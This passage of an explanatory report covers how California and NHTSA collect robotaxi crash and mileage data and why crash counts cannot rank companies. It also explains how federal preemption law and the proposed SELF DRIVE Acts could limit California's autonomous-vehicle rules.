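Now suppose an ambulance takes the robotaxi's passenger to hospital. Both reports are then due by Saturday, 7 November, regardless of the cost of the damage or who hit whom. If the company first hears about the hospital visit from the passenger's lawyer on 20 November, the five days start then. If it later learns something materially new, such as how severe the injury was, it must update the federal report by the 15th of the following month.

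Besides the report, the DMV can require camera footage and sensor data from the 30 seconds before the impact, which the vehicle must record and the company must keep for three years. Since 1 July 2026, a police officer who believes the robotaxi broke a traffic law can also issue a notice of noncompliance. The company normally has 72 hours after receiving the notice to pass it to the DMV.

### Why crash counts can't rank companies

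NHTSA warns that it did not design the programme for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, so the company with the fewest crashes in the data isn't necessarily the safest. The agency collects the reports to spot possible defects early, and for that purpose one unusual crash can matter more than many ordinary ones.

The largest problem with the federal crash data is that they don't include mileage, so they can't be used to compare companies' crash rates. A company that reports 60 crashes in 30 million miles has six times as many crashes as one that reports 10 in one million miles, but only a fifth of the crash rate. In 2026, NHTSA considered adding mileage but decided that it would change the programme's focus and burden, although the agency can demand the figures in an investigation.

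Comparing an ADS with a Level 2 system is harder still, because the order covers minor crashes, such as scraped bumpers, only for an ADS. Robotaxis also record their surroundings in detail, but a carmaker may never hear about a crash in a customer's car. Trends over time are hard to interpret too, because the rules changed in June 2025. A fall in reported minor crashes after that date could simply reflect the new damage threshold.

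Some crashes appear in more than one report. Earlier versions of the order required several companies to report the same crash, and two reports can still exist if the companies have different information. Analysts therefore have to match reports by date, place and vehicle before counting crashes. According to NHTSA, companies have also mislabelled Level 2 systems as ADS and ADS as Level 2.

The data also include crashes that the ADS did not cause. If a speeding driver hits a robotaxi waiting at a red light, the crash goes into the same database as one caused by a robotaxi running the light. Excluding every crash in which another vehicle struck the robotaxi could also remove crashes that the ADS caused, such as a rear-end collision after the robotaxi brakes sharply for no reason.

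Some of these problems are manageable when a company publishes its mileage. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, used crashes from the SGO data and mileage from Waymo's website. It compared Waymo's crash rates over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, through January 2025, with human crash rates for similar vehicles, roads and places. For collisions between vehicles at intersections, Waymo's rate of crashes with a reported injury was 96 percent lower (confidence interval 87 to 99 percent), and its rate of crashes with an airbag deployment was 91 percent lower (76 to 98 percent).

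Human drivers often don't report minor crashes, but the study mostly avoided this problem by focusing on crashes that caused injuries or set off airbags. The differences are also too large for a few misclassified crashes to explain. However, the mileage figures came from Waymo itself, and the study compared Waymo with human drivers, not with Zoox or Tesla. A fair ranking of the three companies would need the same information from each.

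### Does California need its own data?

The industry's general complaint is that companies must report the same information to several governments in different formats. NHTSA acknowledges that some state requirements duplicate its own and encourages states to align them. It estimates that a crash report takes about two hours to prepare, and that the whole programme takes 19,208 hours a year, or roughly 180 per company. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' trade group, and others raised concerns about the estimates.

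For collisions, the complaint is weaker than it was before April, because a company that has prepared the federal report mainly just has to upload it again for California in a different file format. The DMV also made several other concessions during its rulemaking. For instance, it dropped a proposal that companies describe the causes of every hard-braking event, which would have required staff to review each event by hand.

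In return, the DMV gets information it could not get from NHTSA, which says federal law prevents it from giving confidential business information to state governments. California requires the report's "full content", which appears to include the passages a company withholds from the public version, so the DMV can see which software was driving. The DMV also gets the mileage it needs to calculate a crash rate, at least for California.

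The mileage, immobilisation and braking reports add work but don't duplicate the federal order, because NHTSA doesn't regularly collect this information. In May the agency declined to require reports of near misses, saying they would increase the burden. That leaves a considerable gap, since dangerous driving doesn't always end in a crash. When Waymo's cars entered the closed lanes on Route 101 in November, they hit nothing, so the company didn't have to file a crash report with either agency.

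California's new data might not have filled that gap either. A company need not file an immobilisation report when a deployed robotaxi drives through a work zone without getting stuck, and hard-braking reports cover only test vehicles. The DMV can demand an explanation only once it hears of such an incident from the police or the public.

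## Can federal law override California's rules?

Federal law can override California's rules, but at present it displaces very little of what the DMV does. A federal statute can preempt state law expressly, or because the two conflict. For vehicles, the express provision is 49 U.S.C. § 30103. It says that when a federal motor vehicle safety standard (FMVSS) is in effect, a state may set its own standard for the "same aspect of performance" only if it is "identical" to the federal one.

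California therefore couldn't require robotaxis to stop in a shorter distance than the federal brake standard requires, but it could enforce the federal distance. Governments may set higher requirements for vehicles they buy for their own use, so a California transit agency could require better brakes on its driverless shuttles.

The restriction applies only where a federal standard exists. No federal standard yet covers how well an ADS drives, so a state rule on that subject does not have to match one.

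Section 30103 also preserves liability at common law, the law that courts have built up case by case. A pedestrian hit by a robotaxi can sue the company even if the vehicle met every federal standard.

### Conflicts with a federal aim

The Supreme Court has twice considered how far that protection for lawsuits goes. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver injured in a 1987 Honda sued because the car had no airbag. The federal standard required airbags or other automatic restraints in only some of a manufacturer's cars. The Department of Transportation wanted to phase in a mix of devices so that manufacturers could improve the technology and the public would accept it. The Court decided, five to four, that the Act's express words did not block the lawsuit, but that its conflict with the federal standard did, because a legal duty to put an airbag in every car would have defeated the department's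 plan.

The Court reached the opposite result in a similar case, *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011). A passenger wearing only a lap belt died in a crash, and the family argued that Mazda should have fitted a shoulder belt too. The federal standard allowed either a lap belt alone or a lap-and-shoulder belt for that seat. The Court unanimously let the lawsuit continue because preserving the manufacturer's choice was not an important aim of the standard. The department had allowed lap belts mainly because of cost.

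Both cases were about lawsuits, but the same test applies to state regulations. A federal standard that leaves companies a choice displaces stricter state law only if the choice serves a significant federal purpose. Courts look for that purpose in the explanation the agency gave when it issued the standard. In both cases, the Court also considered the government's view at the time of the case.

A state has more freedom to regulate where there is no federal standard. In *Freightliner v. Myrick* (1995), truck manufacturers argued that federal law barred lawsuits over missing antilock brakes. A court had already suspended the relevant federal requirement, so the Supreme Court found no federal standard that could displace state law. A federal agency can sometimes block state rules by deciding that nobody should regulate a subject, but its failure to regulate is not enough by itself.

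This weakens an objection to an earlier DMV draft. R Street Institute's *Coalition provides comments on California's proposed regulations for autonomous vehicles* argued that the DMV would effectively make voluntary NHTSA guidance compulsory and so impinge on "an unexercised NHTSA authority". The practical concern was reasonable, because it is awkward for one agency to judge compliance with another's guidance. But a power that NHTSA has not used usually does not preempt state rules.

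### Testing three California rules

With an ADS, the line between operation, which states regulate, and vehicle performance, which NHTSA regulates, can be hard to draw.

The permit requirement mostly regulates the operation of vehicles, much as a driving licence does. A company without a permit can still build its vehicles in California and sell them elsewhere.

Whether federal law overrides a permit refusal could depend on the DMV's reason for it. If the DMV turned Zoox down because its vehicle has no steering wheel, Zoox could argue that the state was undoing NHTSA's decision to exempt the vehicle. This argument would resemble Honda's in *Geier*, and it might well succeed. The DMV mostly avoids the problem by accepting a federal exemption as part of an application. Refusing a permit because a company hadn't driven enough test miles would be much easier to defend.

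**The safety case requirement** is closer to a rule about vehicle performance than one about operation, because a company's argument depends on how it designed the ADS. The requirement is currently fairly secure from preemption because no federal standard covers the subject.

California's case against preemption is also helped by the DMV's decision not to set a pass mark or prescribe one engineering standard. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV added that companies should keep refining the safety case throughout the life of the ADS. It based its explanation on industry practice and didn't address preemption. A request for a reasoned argument looks less like a "standard" than a required stopping distance does, although a company that lost its permit over an unconvincing argument might see little difference between the two.

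**The emergency-response rules** are the easiest to classify as rules about operation. They implement AB 1777, a 2024 California law. A company must answer emergency officials within 30 seconds, and local officials can send it an electronic message marking an area that its vehicles must leave or avoid. The company then has two minutes to send that instruction to its fleet. The deadline applies only to sending the instruction, so the company isn't automatically in breach if a car is stuck behind a fire engine.

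No FMVSS covers how quickly a company answers the phone or redirects its fleet. When commenters objected that the draft geofencing rule went beyond AB 1777, the DMV changed the wording to match the statute. It explained the change in terms of the limits of its authority under state law, not federal preemption.

Some related requirements do concern equipment. The California DMV lists two-way communication links and access to manual override systems among its new rules for dealing with first responders. Federal law would be more likely to override these requirements if NHTSA adopted its own standards for such equipment.

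The DMV dropped another equipment proposal from a revised draft. It would have required an indicator that first responders could see and understand from outside the vehicle, showing whether the ADS was engaged and whether the vehicle would stay stopped. San Francisco's transport agency, the SFMTA, objected that the law did not require the DMV to drop the proposal and that doing so made emergencies more dangerous. The SFMTA may be right about the danger, but NHTSA already has a detailed standard for exterior lighting, so a California-specific lamp would probably have faced a more serious preemption challenge than the phone line does.

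### How a federal driving standard would change the answer

Federal policy has recently moved towards national rules, but none yet displaces California's. In January 2025, NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme in which companies would give the agency safety information and independent assessments in return for a route to exemptions. NHTSA does not appear to have adopted it, and even if it had, a voluntary programme is not a safety standard that could displace California's rules.

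The Department of Transportation followed in April 2025 with its AV Framework, a set of priorities for regulation. Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills* quotes the department's goal to "unleash innovation by removing unnecessary regulatory barriers". The framework guides federal officials, but states are not legally required to follow it.

In July 2026, about a week after California's 30-second rule took effect, NHTSA also addressed how autonomous vehicles interact with first responders. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* quotes the agency's warning that a vehicle that "cannot safely interact with first responders is a danger to the general public". Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, planned to meet developers about the problem. Because NHTSA demanded fixes but did not issue a new FMVSS, California's more specific deadlines can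 apply alongside the federal demand.

A federal standard for driving would be different. The U.S. Department of Transportation promised "the first safety standards for automated vehicle competency" in *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*, published on 3 September 2026. The strategy itself doesn't impose those standards. In July, Morrison had described how NHTSA would write them. According to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), the agency will first ask the public and the industry which "behavioral competencies" an ADS needs, then develop tests to measure them. Morrison wants to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

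Suppose a federal standard included a test that required an automated driving system to recognise a line of cones from a certain distance and stay out of the closed lane. Once the standard took effect, California could not set a longer distance for the same test, but it could still require companies to meet the federal distance as a condition of a permit.

It is less clear whether federal law would override an order like the DMV's November restriction on Waymo's freeway driving. The DMV could argue that it was responding to one company's conduct on real roads. A company in Waymo's position could reply that it had passed the federal test and that the DMV was in effect demanding a higher standard.

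Preemption would depend largely on how broadly a court read "same aspect of performance". If the phrase covered only recognising cones, the DMV could still review how an ADS handles fog or an approaching ambulance. If NHTSA adopted a standard for general driving competence, much of California's safety case could be at risk.

NHTSA's explanation of the standard would also matter. If the agency described its tests as a minimum and left other questions open because of cost, a court might follow *Williamson* and allow state requirements in areas the tests don't cover. If NHTSA deliberately left companies free to try different designs so that it could learn which worked best, a stricter state rule would look more like the one in *Geier*. The emergency phone line requirement would probably survive either way, because it regulates the company's staff.

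### The two SELF DRIVE Acts

Congress can displace state rules without waiting for NHTSA to write a standard. The House of Representatives passed a bill called the SELF DRIVE Act in 2017, but it died in the Senate. Representative Bob Latta, a Republican from Ohio, introduced U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) on 5 February 2026. Despite the shared name, the two bills would limit the states in different ways:

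| | 2017 bill | 2026 bill, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| What states could not do | Regulate the "design, construction, or performance" of automated vehicles, unless the rule was identical to a federal standard | Prohibit the manufacture or sale of an ADS that has a safety case, or require companies to report covered crashes |
| What states would keep | Areas such as registration, licensing and traffic law, unless a rule was an "unreasonable restriction" on design, construction or performance | Areas such as registration, traffic law, inspections, insurance and congestion management |
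| Common-law liability | Preserved | Preserved |

The 2017 wording would have overridden a rule like California's safety case requirement even where NHTSA had no standard. The 2026 wording appears narrower. It stops states from prohibiting, "in whole or in part", the sale of an ADS or its introduction into interstate commerce if the manufacturer has developed a safety case. California's permit controls the use of vehicles on its roads, so the DMV could argue that the provision doesn't apply. A robotaxi company that never sells its cars could answer that refusing it a permit has much the same effect as such a prohibition.

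Representative Gus Bilirakis offered a replacement text that would complicate this argument. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026) would also preserve state authority over operation "unrelated to the design, construction, or performance" of an ADS. That should protect the emergency phone line, but it offers less protection for a permit decision that depends on how well the ADS drives. Even if the list of protected powers doesn't cover the permit, a company challenging it would still have to show that the permit amounted to a prohibited restriction on sale or introduction into commerce.

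California would most clearly lose the power to require crash reports. Companies would instead report crashes to a national database that state agencies could access. Reports would be due 30 days after a crash or 10 days after the company had notice of it, whichever was later, compared with five days for serious crashes now. California could probably keep its separate mileage and immobilisation reports, because the ban covers only information about crashes.

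The bill would also require NHTSA to issue a safety standard by 30 September 2027 that made companies prepare safety cases. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's analysis of the draft, called this "very different" from earlier federal standards. A company would have to give NHTSA its safety case on request, but would not need the agency's approval before selling the vehicle. Once in effect, the standard could also trigger the existing "identical" rule in section 30103. California could enforce the federal version, but it might lose the parts of its own safety case requirement that went further.

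#### Where the bills stand

A House subcommittee advanced the 2026 bill by 12 votes to 11 on 10 February. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat who had co-sponsored the bill, withdrew her support and voted no. She still expected Congress to agree on a law eventually.

The bill was not among the 16 that the full committee approved in May (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *E&C Advances 16 Bills to Full House*, 2026). In June, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) reported that the committee had not reached bipartisan consensus on it. The committee's leaders still hoped to include it in a large highway bill.

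That highway bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, contains separate rules for driverless trucks and buses. A committee approved it by 62 to 2, and this is the vote that Peters and colleagues' article describes, despite its title. The bill would require a national safety-case standard within two years and confirm that existing federal preemption of state truck-safety laws also covers automated trucks. This could matter a great deal to California, because in 2018 the federal truck-safety agency used its existing power to override the state's meal and rest break rules for truck drivers, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision.

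*Graves* (Ogozalek, 2026) reported in July that the highway bill would not reach the House floor until after the August recess. By 6 November, *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* (Davis, 2026) was urging Congress to abandon the bill and begin again. Neither bill appears to have become law as of early December, and both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

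### One national rule or state power?

Businesses mainly complain about having to meet different rules in different states. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued in its *Letter for the Record on SELF DRIVE Act* (2026) that the bill would prevent a "patchwork" of state rules and make the Department of Transportation complete important safety regulations. An industry group representing Waymo and other companies also pushed for the bill, while unions opposed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026).

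The cost argument is persuasive for rules about the physical vehicle. If California and Texas required different brakes or warning lights, a manufacturer would waste money and passengers would gain little. The argument is less persuasive for a rule about answering the phone, which doesn't require a company to redesign anything.

Interstate travel matters most for trucks. A company that wants to run a driverless truck from Phoenix to Los Angeles needs either California's permission for the last part of the trip or a driver waiting at the border. The American Trucking Associations supports a separate bill, the Uniform Vehicle Safety Standards Act, to keep vehicle safety rules consistent across states (Guthrie, 2026, *ATA backs bill to preserve universal vehicle safety regulations*). Differences between state rules could grow, because states are now writing their own rules for driverless trucks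 amid public wariness and lawsuits (Chenoweth, 2026, *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*). Most robotaxis stay in one metropolitan area, so they need uniform operating rules much less.

Cities argue that they have to deal with problems that look minor from Washington. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) links the city's concerns to Fourth of July traffic jams and malfunctions during a power outage. Supporters of the 2026 bill can point out that it leaves traffic law and congestion management to states and cities. Under the bill, a city could close a street to traffic, but California might not be able to demand evidence that an ADS can handle a traffic light outage.

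Latta responds to safety concerns by arguing that a national law would fill a gap, Briceno (2026) reports in *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*. The gap is real. But under the bill as introduced, states would lose some of their power once a manufacturer had its own safety case, even if NHTSA had never looked at it and the federal government had tested nothing.

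A law could avoid this by leaving state safety reviews in place until a federal driving standard took effect. Companies would have to deal with differing state rules for longer, possibly until 2029 on NHTSA's current plans. In the meantime, states could still act within days when a fleet starts making dangerous mistakes.
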